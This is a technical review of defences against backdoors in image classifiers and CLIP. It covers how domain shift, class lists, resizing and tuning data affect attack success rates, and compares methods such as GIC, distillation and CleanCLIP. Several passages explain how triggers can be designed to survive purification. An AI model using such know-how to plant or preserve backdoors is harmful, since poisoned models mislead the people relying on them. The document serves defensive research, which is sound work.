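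Hendrycks and colleagues also measured the size of the shift with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images. The distance was about 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and 50.40 between its validation set and ImageNet-A. Backdoor researchers could make "domain shift" less vague by reporting the same measure for their own two domains.

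For CLIP, a "foreign" domain is one that is foreign to the purification data. ImageNet contains few drawings, if any, but the web images used to train CLIP probably included many. The ImageNet-R team made a similar point about models pre-trained on Instagram, where renditions are common. CLIP may therefore recognise sketches well until a defender tunes it on photographs, and a test on sketches can reveal the resulting drop in accuracy.

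### Datasets with only 200 classes

A backdoor test on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A needs to include the target class among the possible answers. If the model can choose only from the dataset's 200 classes and the target is not one of them, the ASR is zero whether or not the backdoor works.

The usual target, "banana", passes this check. The appendix of *Natural Adversarial Examples* has two class lists for ImageNet-A, and "banana" is on both. One of the lists also contains "strawberry" and "pirate ship", which suggests it is really the list for ImageNet-R. "Accordion" is also on both lists. "Samoyed" is on neither, so a backdoor with that target would need a longer list of answers.

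Cutting the list also changes the rates themselves. Let $z_k(x)$ be the model's score for class $k$, let $K$ be the full list of 1,000 classes, and let $S$ be the 200 that remain. If the target $t$ is in $S$, then

$$\arg\max_{k\in K} z_k(x\oplus\delta) = t \;\Longrightarrow\; \arg\max_{k\in S} z_k(x\oplus\delta) = t$$

If the target class scores higher than the 999 other classes, it also scores higher than any 199 of them. Every attack that succeeds with the full list therefore succeeds with the short one, and some that failed may now succeed. Suppose the target is "banana", and a triggered picture scores highest for "zucchini" and second highest for "banana". The attack fails with all 1,000 classes. Neither 200-class list contains "zucchini", so the same picture counts as a success with the short list.

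The same argument applies to clean accuracy, so shortening the list of answers can only raise both rates or leave them unchanged on a given set of pictures. Comparing ImageNet with 1,000 answers to ImageNet-R with 200 would mix this effect with the change of domain. ResNet-50's published accuracy is 76.1% on all of ImageNet but 92.1% on ordinary pictures from the 200 ImageNet-R classes, which suggests how large the effect can be. The higher figure reflects both the shorter list and a choice of classes that are easier to tell apart.

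When domain B covers only 200 of domain A's 1,000 classes, researchers can match the two tests by testing domain A on the same 200 classes and limiting the model's answers to those classes, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for their classifiers. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A use different sets of 200 classes, so each needs its own domain A baseline. Letting the model choose from all 1,000 classes on domain B removes the effect of having fewer possible answers, but the two tests still cover different classes.

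### How resizing and cropping can change the trigger

Image models usually take inputs of a fixed size, so software resizes and crops each picture first. If the researcher adds the trigger before this step, the trigger's final size depends on the original picture.

Suppose a model takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the software shrinks a picture's shorter side to 224 pixels and then crops to the centre. In a picture of 500 by 375 pixels, a 16-pixel patch shrinks to about 9.6 pixels, with 36% of its original area. In a picture of 1,000 by 750 pixels, it shrinks to 4.8 pixels. The crop also removes about 37 pixels from each of the left and right sides of the resized picture, so a patch in a corner disappears completely.

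Cropping and shrinking can weaken other triggers too. Cropping cuts off the edges of a pattern blended into the whole picture. Shrinking removes fine detail, which could damage the text hidden by ISSBA, and it reduces how far WaNet shifts parts of the picture. Since web sketches and Flickr photographs may differ in size and shape, the same trigger file can produce a weaker trigger on one domain than on the other. A defence would then appear to transfer well because the attack had partly failed.

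To avoid this, researchers should resize and crop the pictures first, then add the trigger at the same strength in both domains. An attacker may have to add the trigger before the software processes the picture, but researchers should test separately whether the trigger survives that processing.

### Reference measurements

The same trigger can work better on one domain than another. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the ASR of BadNets without a defence ranged from 66.63% on ImageNet-R to 92.97% on ImageNet-A. An ASR of 10% after purification would therefore be a larger drop on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-R. Kong and colleagues compare three defences on shifted data, but the main text of their paper doesn't report the ASR without a defence on that data.

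The test also needs an unpoisoned model, because a model can assign some pictures to the target class without any backdoor, particularly on an unfamiliar domain. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, show a picture that a classifier confidently labelled "banana" until they changed its colours. Running the unpoisoned model on triggered images from domain B shows how often it predicts the target class without a backdoor. This check matters most for BadCLIP, whose patch is designed to move pictures towards the target class even in an unpoisoned CLIP.

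Testing the unpoisoned model on triggered pictures also shows how much the trigger lowers accuracy by hiding or distorting the picture. Zhang and colleagues' unpoisoned model classified 62.01% of ImageNet pictures correctly without a trigger, 58.29% with the BadNets patch, 55.34% with the BadCLIP patch and 54.16% with the Blended pattern. Even a perfect defence could not be expected to recover those four to eight points.

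Finally, researchers should tune the same defence on domain B. If it also fails there, the cause is the defence or the difficulty of the images, not the transfer from domain A. Zhang and colleagues did this for Caltech101 and OxfordPets, tuning prompts on each dataset as well as on ImageNet, but not for the four ImageNet variants.

Such a reference requires splitting a dataset meant only for testing. ImageNet-Sketch has 50 pictures per class, so a team could tune on 16 and test on 34. ImageNet-V2 has only ten per class, too few for the usual 16. ImageNet-A averages enough pictures per class, but tuning on it may achieve little. When Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of the dataset, its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%. The defence tuned on domain A must be tested on the same held-out pictures.

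### A fair comparison between defences

If two defences use different purification data, a difference in their results may come from the data. In the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues, CleanCLIP had far more data than the visual prompts, but the prompts' data was closer to the test data. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every defence an auxiliary set 5% the size of the original training set and comparing the defences on each type of data.

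Equal data is harder to arrange for CLIP, because CleanCLIP needs captions and the prompts need class labels. A team could turn labels into captions with templates such as "a photo of a banana" and give both methods the same pictures. This would make the comparison fairer but might put CleanCLIP at a disadvantage, since template captions contain less information than real ones. Reporting CleanCLIP's results with both kinds of data would be most informative.

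Results also vary by chance. If the ASR is 2% on about 10,000 triggered pictures, the standard error from the choice of test pictures is about 0.14 percentage points. That figure assumes a fixed model, and the ASR could change by more with another draw of 16 pictures per class or other starting values for the prompt. Wei and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported error bars. Zhang and colleagues answer the statistical significance question in their conference checklist by pointing to experiments with different settings. Those experiments show how sensitive the defence is to its settings, but not how much results differ between runs with the same settings. Ideally, a team would also repeat the poisoning, because each poisoned model is one example of what an attack can produce.

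If researchers use results from domain B to choose a defence's settings, the test no longer shows how the defence handles an unforeseen domain. This happens, for example, when they try several learning rates and keep the one with the lowest ASR on sketches. Hendrycks and colleagues rejected a method for detecting unfamiliar images, a related problem, because it tunes its settings on such images, which they call "a criticized practice".

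A real defender also can't choose settings by ASR, even on domain A, or tailor them to the attack. Zhang and colleagues gave CleanCLIP a learning rate of 0.000005 against four attacks and 0.000003 against WaNet and ISSBA on ImageNet. They explain that they tried to preserve clean accuracy as well as lower ASR, but a defender who doesn't know which attack took place couldn't vary the learning rate in this way. A realistic test would choose one group of settings by clean accuracy on held-out images from domain A, then use it against every attack and on every test domain.

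## Image classifiers cleaned with data from another source

A defender who has no images from the domain a model was trained on may have to tune the model on images from another domain. The test images still come from the original domain.

Recent papers still test defences with tuning data from the same source as the test data. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) assumes the defender has 5% of the training set. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tunes on 1% of the test set. Its method estimates the target class, then trains the model on clean pictures of other classes until the highest non-target score exceeds the target's score by at least 3. Over nine attacks on CIFAR-10, it cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 96.80% to 0.53%. The method directly widens this margin only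 on the tuning pictures, and the main experiments use none from another source.

### Five sources of clean pictures

In their study of auxiliary data, Wei and colleagues used CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. Every defence received a clean set 5% the size of the original training set (2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10) from one of five sources:

- Seen data are clean pictures from the model's own training set. The researchers knew which pictures they had poisoned, so this is a best case that a real defender could only approximate by filtering.
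- Reserved data are the 5% of the original training set that the researchers held back from training.
- Brightness-changed data have a change of lighting that the training pictures lacked.
- Synthetic data come from generative models.
- External data, available only for CIFAR-10, are ImageNet photographs selected for the task and shrunk to the same size.

The seven attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, SIG, SSBA, a low-frequency pattern (LF) and Input-aware, in which a network generates a different trigger for each picture. All used a poisoning rate of 10%.

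Two of the seven defences change little of the model. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for neurons that react strongly to small disturbances and switches them off. The Neural Polarizer defence (NPD) inserts a small trainable layer that filters the features and leaves the other weights frozen. The other five tune the model's weights:

- Plain fine-tuning (FT) continues training on the clean pictures.
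- FT-SAM does the same with an optimiser that looks for weights where small changes barely raise the loss.
- FST pushes the final layer away from its old direction.
- NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to match the copy's internal attention maps.
- SAU simulates possible triggers and trains the model to resist them.

### Why accuracy falls more than the attack success rate

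For BadNets on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues report these results for six of the defences. Each cell gives clean accuracy (CA), then ASR.

| Defence | Reserved | Brightness-changed | Synthetic | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 89.03% / 1.28% | 86.91% / 0.28% | 88.44% / 0.46% | 82.74% / 0.00% |
| NPD | 87.85% / 0.20% | 87.58% / 0.38% | 87.30% / 1.00% | 84.33% / 0.11% |
| FT | 88.72% / 1.90% | 88.23% / 1.57% | 86.19% / 3.23% | 76.42% / 1.67% |
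| FT-SAM | 90.20% / 1.22% | 89.72% / 1.58% | 87.82% / 0.83% | 79.66% / 0.80% |
| FST | 86.53% / 0.23% | 86.31% / 0.53% | 85.04% / 0.29% | 77.55% / 0.29% |
| SAU | 86.79% / 0.68% | 87.58% / 1.73% | 88.50% / 0.42% | 79.87% / 0.78% |

When plain fine-tuning used external instead of reserved data, accuracy fell by 12.3 points, from 88.72% to 76.42%, while the attack success rate (ASR) changed little, from 1.90% to 1.67%. The other defences lost between 3.5 and 10.5 points of accuracy, and no ASR in the table exceeds 3.23%. Wei and colleagues conclude in their abstract that data from other sources significantly degrade defensive performance, but in this experiment nearly all of the damage is to accuracy.

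Part of the explanation is in what the two rates count. To be accurate, the model must tell ten classes apart, so losing almost any useful feature lowers its accuracy. An attack succeeds only if the triggered picture gets one particular label. Once tuning has broken the link between the patch and that label, a damaged model makes mistakes of all kinds, and few of them happen to match the target class. If the trigger had no effect at all and mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong classes, a classifier with $K$ classes would have

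$$\text{ASR} \approx \frac{1-\text{CA}}{K-1}$$

For plain fine-tuning, this gives 1.3% with reserved data and 2.6% with external data. The measured 1.67% with external data is below what ordinary mistakes could produce, so it shows no sign of a surviving backdoor. However, real mistakes are not evenly spread, so an unpoisoned model tuned on the same pictures would be a better reference.

The training objective also contributes to the damage, because fine-tuning on external data computes the loss only on shrunken ImageNet photographs. Features that only CIFAR-10 pictures need can therefore fade without increasing the loss. The normalisation layers may add to the damage, because during tuning they re-estimate the typical range of their inputs from the external pictures. Wei and colleagues did not test this separately.

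A dataset's distance from the training data in the model's feature space doesn't reliably predict how much accuracy the model will lose. In plots of the backdoored model's features, the synthetic and external images both lay far from the training images. But with plain fine-tuning, synthetic data lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points compared with reserved data, about a fifth of the loss from external data. With SAU, accuracy was higher with synthetic data than with reserved data.

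Synthetic data did much worse on Tiny ImageNet. After FT-SAM used synthetic pictures to tune a model with a BadNets backdoor, the model's accuracy was 15.39% and its ASR was 0.04%. The low ASR is misleading on its own because the model misclassified most pictures. On GTSRB, the same defence kept 90.08% accuracy. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so 5% of its training set is only about 25 pictures per class, which may have contributed to the loss of accuracy.

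BadNets is also an easy test of ASR. When Wei and colleagues used FT-SAM with external data against six attacks on CIFAR-10, five had an ASR between 0.63% and 3.32%, but Blended still had 10.07%. The BadNets results therefore don't hold for every trigger, though without the matching result for reserved data, it is unclear how much of the remaining ASR is due to the external data.

### Pruning compared with tuning

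Wei and colleagues conclude that ANP and NPD are slightly less sensitive to the source of the clean data because they change fewer of the model's parameters. The results with external data support this. ANP and NPD lost an average of 4.9 points of accuracy compared with using reserved data, while the four tuning methods in the table lost 9.7.

The brightness-changed data do not fit the pattern. ANP lost 2.1 points on them, more than any tuning method, and SAU gained 0.8. Pruning also relies on the clean pictures to choose which neurons to switch off, so it can go wrong when those pictures are unusual. The comparison is also narrow, since ANP is the only one of the two methods that prunes.

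Changing less of the model also risks leaving the backdoor in place. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compared ANP with plain fine-tuning on matched data. On CIFAR-10, ANP left an average ASR of 1.56% over six attacks, against 21.31% for fine-tuning. On ten ImageNet classes, however, ANP left 96.9% over four attacks, against 1.7% for fine-tuning. Protecting accuracy better on foreign data is therefore not enough reason to choose pruning.

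### Adjusting foreign pictures to the model

Wei and colleagues' own remedy, Guided Input Calibration (GIC), changes the pictures before the defence uses them. It freezes the backdoored model and looks for a small change to each picture that makes the model more confident of the correct label. In the experiments, the change is a pattern $v_x$ added to the picture $x$:

$$\min_{v_x}\; \ell\big(h_{\theta_0}(x+v_x),\, y\big) \qquad \text{subject to } \|v_x\|_\infty \le 0.1$$

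Here $h_{\theta_0}$ is the backdoored classifier, $\ell$ is the classification loss and $y$ is the picture's label. The constraint limits the change in each pixel value to 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. The search starts with no change and takes 100 optimisation steps for each picture. It is the reverse of an adversarial attack, in which an attacker looks for a small change that raises the loss. The defender then uses the adjusted pictures in any ordinary purification method.

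The results for external data and BadNets were:

| Defence | CA without GIC | CA with GIC | ASR without GIC | ASR with GIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 82.74% | 86.48% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| NPD | 84.33% | 86.06% | 0.11% | 0.08% |
| FT | 76.42% | 85.06% | 1.67% | 1.14% |
| FT-SAM | 79.66% | 86.99% | 0.80% | 1.31% |
| FST | 77.55% | 84.35% | 0.29% | 1.02% |
| SAU | 79.87% | 83.98% | 0.78% | 1.22% |

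Plain fine-tuning gained the most accuracy, from 76.42% to 85.06%. Across the six defences, GIC recovered between half and three quarters of the accuracy lost by using external instead of reserved data. It also raised accuracy for every defence with the other three data sources, though often by less than one point. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised FT-SAM's accuracy against BadNets from 15.39% to 39.62%, but most pictures were still misclassified.

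The attack success rate (ASR) rose in 15 of the 24 combinations of defence and data source, including every one with FT-SAM, FST or SAU. None of the increases reached one percentage point. With FT-SAM and external data, the ASR rose for five of the six attacks, though for Blended it only rose from 10.07% to 10.47%. The GIC tables have no error bars, so many of these changes could be due to chance, but the consistent increases for three defences suggest that using external data slightly weakens them.

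Wei and colleagues attribute this drawback to calibration making pictures from another source more like the original data, which weakens their tendency to push the weights away from their backdoored values. The calibration objective may also contribute. Calibration stops once the model classifies the adjusted pictures with confidence, so tuning starts with a low loss and has less to correct. That would preserve both accuracy and the backdoor. Plain fine-tuning is an exception, because GIC lowered its ASR with all four data sources.

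### Calibration by a backdoored model

GIC uses the backdoored model to guide its adjustments to the tuning pictures, because the defender has no clean model and no original pictures. This is fairly safe for most classes, since adding a trigger-like pattern would push the prediction towards the target class and raise the loss. For pictures of the target class, however, such a pattern is an easy way to lower the loss, because the backdoored model associates the trigger with that class. Tuning on the adjusted pictures could then restore the backdoor.

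The limit of 0.1 is meant to prevent this, but how well it works depends on the trigger. A white BadNets patch on a dark background needs a change much larger than 0.1. A Blended pattern $b$ at 20% strength changes each pixel of a picture $x$ by $0.2\,(b-x)$, which is within the limit wherever $b$ and $x$ differ by no more than half the brightness range. In Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the SIG pattern has a strength of 20 brightness steps out of 255, or about 0.08, so the whole pattern would fit within the limit.

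Wei and colleagues checked the adjusted pictures and found no characteristics of poisoned data, even for attacks that change pictures only slightly. The small increases in ASR also suggest that calibration did not rebuild the triggers. With FT-SAM and external data, for example, the ASR for SIG rose from 0.63% to 1.33%. An attacker who knew about GIC could design a faint trigger to fit within the limit, and the main experiments do not include such an attack.

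The paper also offers a theorem to support the claim that calibration makes foreign pictures resemble the training data. It covers a classifier with two classes, a feature extractor $\phi$ and a final layer $w$. Suppose that the model gives an adjusted picture $g(x)$ and a training picture $x'$ the same probability $p$ for one of the classes, and that no feature vector is longer than $M$. Then

$$\|\phi(g(x)) - \phi(x')\|^2 \;\le\; 4M^2 - \frac{4}{\|w\|^2}\left(\log\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^2$$

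The inequality is correct and has a short proof. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two feature vectors. Equal probabilities mean equal scores, so $w^\top a = w^\top b = s$, where $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The sum $a+b$ must then have a length of at least $2|s|/\|w\|$, and

$$\|a-b\|^2 = 2\|a\|^2 + 2\|b\|^2 - \|a+b\|^2 \;\le\; 4M^2 - \frac{4s^2}{\|w\|^2}$$

The proof holds for any two inputs with the same predicted probability, even if they have nothing else in common. It assumes nothing about calibration or training data.

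The bound is also loose. Two vectors no longer than $M$ are at most $2M$ apart, and the theorem improves on this much only when the score is close to its maximum, $M\|w\|$. At a confidence of 99.9%, the score is about 6.9. If $M\|w\|$ were 20, the theorem would limit the distance to $1.88M$, only slightly less than $2M$.

A more serious problem is that the model's training set includes the poisoned pictures. The model confidently assigns them to the target class too, so the training picture $x'$ in the theorem may itself be poisoned. So the theorem doesn't establish whether calibration has moved a target-class picture towards clean pictures or towards triggered ones.

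Wei and colleagues also plot the external pictures' features before and after calibration, and the calibrated features overlap with those of the training pictures. But some overlap is expected, because the features come from the same model whose output the calibration optimised. The best evidence for GIC is its gain in accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test pictures.

### Cleaning without labels

GIC and the tuning methods it was paired with need a correct label for every clean picture, but pictures from another source may not belong to any of the model's classes. Pang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the backdoored model's predictions instead of labels. Their method is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an old one (the teacher).

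The student starts as a copy of the backdoored teacher with some weights replaced by random values. For each layer $l$,

$$W_l^{\text{student}} = (1-m_l)\odot W_l^{\text{teacher}} + m_l \odot W_l^{\text{random}}$$

where $m_l$ is a random mask of zeros and ones and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The share of replaced weights rises from 1% in the first layers to 27% in the last blocks, and the final classification layer has 10%. Early layers detect simple features that are hard to recover once lost, while Pang and colleagues found that randomising deeper layers weakened the backdoor and kept more of the ordinary classes apart.

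The student then trains on the unlabelled pictures to match the teacher's probabilities. With $q^{\text{T}}_k$ and $q^{\text{S}}_k$ for the probabilities that teacher and student give to class $k$, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_k q^{\text{T}}_k(x)\,\log\frac{q^{\text{T}}_k(x)}{q^{\text{S}}_k(x)}\right], \qquad q_k(x) = \frac{\exp(z_k(x)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j(x)/\tau)}$$

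Here $z_k$ is the score for class $k$, and a larger $\tau$ spreads the probability more evenly over the classes.

The random weights are essential because an exact copy of the teacher would have zero loss from the start, so training would leave the backdoor untouched. Randomising damages both the ordinary behaviour and the backdoor, and distillation then restores whatever behaviour the teacher shows on the clean pictures. The method works if the teacher shows its ordinary behaviour on those pictures and little of the backdoor.

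Varying the share of weights replaced in each layer matters less than the method's description suggests. On matched CIFAR-10 images, replacing a larger share in later layers gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 3.74% and an accuracy of 91.59%, while replacing the same share in every layer gave 3.87% and 91.39%. Replacing a larger share in the early layers gave the lowest ASR, 2.11%, but reduced accuracy to 86.30%.

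### Where the unlabelled method fell short

Pang and colleagues trained 14 backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each of six attacks, varying the target class and the random seed. They cleaned the models with 2,500 images from CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet or GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. They also built a more varied set, Tiny-ImageNet++, with 20 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One of the attacks, LC (label-consistent), adds corner patches to target-class images and distorts the images so that the model relies on the patches.

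The table gives the average ASR for each attack, with accuracy in the last row.

| | No defence | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet++ | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.93% | 3.00% | 4.47% | 3.03% | 11.30% |
| Blended | 100.00% | 4.90% | 61.75% | 11.87% | 6.68% |
| Input-aware | 91.35% | 1.96% | 1.52% | 1.52% | 1.62% |
| LC | 99.55% | 1.81% | 1.95% | 1.46% | 3.49% |
| SIG | 95.09% | 0.91% | 14.58% | 17.79% | 0.98% |
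| WaNet | 97.15% | 9.86% | 7.62% | 22.60% | 83.89% |
| Mean ASR | 97.18% | 3.74% | 15.32% | 9.71% | 17.99% |
| Mean CA | 92.74% | 91.59% | 91.06% | 91.99% | 82.59% |

Cleaning with Tiny ImageNet pictures gave accuracy only half a point lower than cleaning with matched ones, but left an ASR of 61.75% for Blended and 14.58% for SIG. Cleaning with traffic signs worked well against both of those attacks but failed against WaNet, leaving an ASR of 83.89%. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which foreign source to avoid, and can't tell from accuracy that the Blended backdoor remains.

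Wei and colleagues found the reverse for BadNets, where external data lowered accuracy and left the ASR almost unchanged. The choice of attack accounts for some of the difference. Pang and colleagues' method also removed BadNets when it used Tiny ImageNet images, and the Blended attack kept the highest ASR both in that test and in Wei and colleagues' test of FT-SAM with external data.

The source of the labels probably matters too. Labels from outside can contradict the model's predictions and force large corrections, which reduce accuracy but may also disturb the backdoor. A student that copies its teacher's predictions avoids this conflict. Pang and colleagues found that copying the full probabilities also helps. When the student learned only the teacher's top class for each Tiny ImageNet picture, average accuracy fell from 91.06% to 88.77% and the ASR rose slightly, to 16.53%. The two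 studies used different versions of ResNet-18 and chose their ImageNet pictures differently, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

Using more pictures from another source did not always improve the defence. When Pang and colleagues increased the number from 500 to 5,000, the ASR rose for Blended, SIG and WaNet. They suggest that some web pictures contain faint noise similar to these triggers, which would activate the backdoor in the teacher. This may not fully explain the rise, because the ASR also increased for the same three attacks when the number of matched CIFAR-10 pictures doubled from 2,500 to 5,000. It went from 9.86% to 16.67% for WaNet and rose by less than 0.3 points for the others. Each training run made 100 passes over the data, so a larger set also meant more updates, which may have led the student to copy its teacher more closely.

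Variety in the tuning images seems more useful than quantity. With the total fixed at 2,000 images, the attack success rate tended to fall as the number of ImageNet classes in the tuning set grew. This may be why Tiny-ImageNet++ did much better than Tiny ImageNet against Blended, although it did worse against SIG and WaNet.

### When foreign pictures contain the trigger pattern

Distillation relies on clean pictures not activating the backdoor. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on ImageNet classifiers, using students of a different size from the teacher. For BadNets, Blended, WaNet and an attack that imitates reflections, the teachers had an ASR of at least 96% and the students less than 1%. Those students trained on clean ImageNet pictures for 100 passes, so the result is weak evidence of how well distillation would work for a defender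 with a few thousand pictures from another source.

But the backdoor survived when Lee and colleagues tied it to patterns that already occur in ordinary pictures. The clean data then activated the backdoor often enough for the student to learn it, and the students' ASR stayed above 94% even when the clean data came from another source. The ASR was 100% with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and at least 94.76% with computer-rendered pictures, which reduced the student's clean accuracy to about 15%.

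One dataset did bring the ASR to zero. It contained pictures from 50 ImageNet classes that did not include the target class. When the 50 classes included the target, the ASR was at least 94.68%. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the absence of pictures that would pass on the backdoor. But a student trained without pictures of the target class is also unlikely to predict that class for any picture, so the ASR may be zero partly because the student never learned the class.

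## Fine-tuning the whole of CLIP on image–caption pairs

Defenders who fine-tune the whole of CLIP need captions instead of class labels, and can use captioned images from a public collection. The two standard methods are plain contrastive fine-tuning and CleanCLIP. Kong and colleagues use both as baselines when they test learned prompts on shifted ImageNet sets.

### Plain contrastive fine-tuning

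Plain fine-tuning continues CLIP's original training on clean pairs. Each step takes a batch of $N$ images with their captions. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the vectors of image $i$ and its caption, scaled to length one. The loss is

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(a_i\cdot b_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(a_i\cdot b_k/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(a_i\cdot b_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(a_k\cdot b_i/\tau)}\right]$$

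The first term is small when each image lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when each caption is closer to its own image than to the other images.

Bansal and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs, then tuned it on 100,000 clean pairs from the same collection. For BadNets, plain fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only from 99.94% to 99.8%.

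Liang and colleagues found the method more useful. It reduced the ASR for BadNets from 96.34% to 64.52%. They had added their backdoor to OpenAI's pretrained CLIP by training it for ten passes over 500,000 pairs at a low learning rate, whereas Bansal and colleagues had trained their model from random weights for 64 passes on poisoned pairs. A backdoor may be easier to remove when it is added by brief training late in the process, but neither team tested this.

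### What CleanCLIP adds

CleanCLIP makes an altered copy of every image and caption. Automatic edits change the look of the image, and small edits change the words of the caption. With $\tilde a_i$ and $\tilde b_i$ for the vectors of the altered copies, the method adds a second loss:

$$L_{\text{SS}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(a_i\cdot \tilde a_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(a_i\cdot \tilde a_k/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(b_i\cdot \tilde b_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(b_i\cdot \tilde b_k/\tau)}\right]$$

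$$L_{\text{CleanCLIP}} = \lambda_1 L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SS}}$$

The first half of $L_{\text{SS}}$ compares images only with images, and the second half compares captions only with captions. Bansal and colleagues reasoned that making each encoder arrange its inputs independently should weaken the link between trigger and caption that the image–text loss created during poisoning.

$L_{\text{SS}}$ trains the encoder to keep an image's vector stable when its appearance changes. Some of that stability seems to extend to triggers, even though the loss never involves them. For Blended, the average distance between an image and its triggered copy fell from 1.62 to 0.57 after CleanCLIP, close to the 0.4 in a clean model.

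Bansal and colleagues also tuned with each loss alone, on the same 100,000 pairs. Each table cell gives clean accuracy (CA) on ImageNet, then ASR. Accuracy is low throughout because they trained the model on only 3 million pairs. Their label-consistent attack adds a patch to images whose captions already mention bananas.

| Attack | Before tuning | $L_{\text{CLIP}}$ only | $L_{\text{SS}}$ only | Both (CleanCLIP) |
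|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 19.06% / 99.94% | 18.49% / 99.8% | 13.05% / 0.9% | 18.10% / 10.46% |
| Blended | 18.33% / 99.45% | 17.83% / 99.0% | 11.09% / 0.5% | 18.14% / 9.8% |
| WaNet | 18.83% / 99.17% | 17.87% / 98.0% | 12.79% / 0.02% | 18.69% / 0.1% |
| Label-consistent | 19.33% / 83.58% | 18.43% / 70.12% | 13.43% / 0.9% | 18.99% / 11.08% |

With $L_{\text{SS}}$ alone, the backdoor almost disappears, but accuracy falls by about a third. Nothing in that loss keeps images aligned with captions, so the model loses both the link between the trigger and "banana" and many of the links it needs for ordinary classification. Adding $L_{\text{CLIP}}$ preserves the useful links but raises the ASR. A larger $\lambda_2$ improves this trade-off. When Bansal and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 8, the ASR for Blended fell steadily while accuracy hardly changed.

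The combined loss offers little protection if the data are poisoned. When Bansal and colleagues used it for the original training on poisoned CC3M, the ASR was still 90.72% for BadNets and 99.16% for Blended.

### How much clean data CleanCLIP needs

With fewer clean pairs from CC3M, CleanCLIP left these ASRs:

| Attack | 10,000 pairs | 50,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 53.00% | 50.32% | 10.46% |
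| Blended | 5.9% | 1.74% | 7.2% |
| WaNet | 0.16% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Label-consistent | 27.52% | 20.28% | 11.08% |
| Average | 21.65% | 18.09% | 7.21% |

The average ASR falls with more data mainly because of BadNets, which accounts for over 90% of the drop between 50,000 and 100,000 pairs. The ASR for Blended rose over the same range. Bansal and colleagues also report an ASR for Blended of 9.8% in their main comparison and 7.2% here, apparently for the same setting, so differences of a few percentage points may mean little.

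The two attacks that survive fine-tuning on small datasets both use a visible patch, while patterns spread over the whole image are easier to remove. This may be because CleanCLIP's image edits change colours and shapes across the whole picture, so they resemble a blend or a warp more than a small patch.

Runs with more data also made more weight updates. By default, each run made ten passes in batches of 64, so 10,000 pairs gave about 1,600 updates and 100,000 pairs gave about 15,600. The smaller sets may have failed partly because they gave fewer updates. Repeating the 10,000 pairs for 100 passes would separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of the number of updates.

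CleanCLIP also works less well when there are more poisoned pairs. In a separate BadNets experiment with 100,000 clean pairs and $\lambda_2 = 8$, it left an ASR of 2.38% with 75 poisoned examples and 7.7% with 1,500. When Bansal and colleagues poisoned OpenAI's stronger CLIP with 1,500 pairs out of 500,000, CleanCLIP still left an ASR of 17%, down from 94.6%, despite using 250,000 clean pairs.

### Clean captions from another corpus

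All these purification pairs came from CC3M, the source of the poisoned data. Bansal and colleagues also tried 100,000 pairs from SBU Captions, a collection of captioned web photographs, or from COCO, whose captions describe everyday scenes. The average ASR was 6.92% with SBU and 9.76% with COCO, similar to the result with CC3M. Clean accuracy was lower, at about 15% compared with about 18.5% after tuning on CC3M.

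Bansal and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the difference between the collections. However, they also used a learning rate of 0.0005 for the borrowed pairs, 50 times the default, and raised $\lambda_2$ from 1 to 8. Either change could lower both accuracy and ASR. They chose the settings that gave the best results, but a defender who cannot measure the ASR could not choose settings this way.

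Liang and colleagues ran a second test on OpenAI's CLIP, again poisoned with CC3M. They applied CleanCLIP with 100,000 pairs from SBU. The *Supplementary Material of “BadCLIP”* (2024) also reports a run with 85,000 pairs from COCO. The table shows the ASR on ImageNet, with average accuracy in the last row.

| Attack | No defence | CleanCLIP, CC3M | CleanCLIP, SBU | CleanCLIP, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
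| BadNets | 96.34% | 17.13% | 10.51% | 21.83% |
| Blended | 97.69% | 18.43% | 28.50% | 5.12% |
| SIG | 80.38% | 21.72% | 5.87% | 2.06% |
| SSBA | 50.28% | 4.13% | 10.61% | 5.57% |
| TrojVQA | 98.21% | 44.30% | 49.01% | 41.39% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 89.60% | 87.21% | 79.96% |
| Mean ASR | 86.95% | 32.55% | 31.95% | 25.99% |
| Mean CA | 58.80% | 54.00% | 49.71% | 49.33% |

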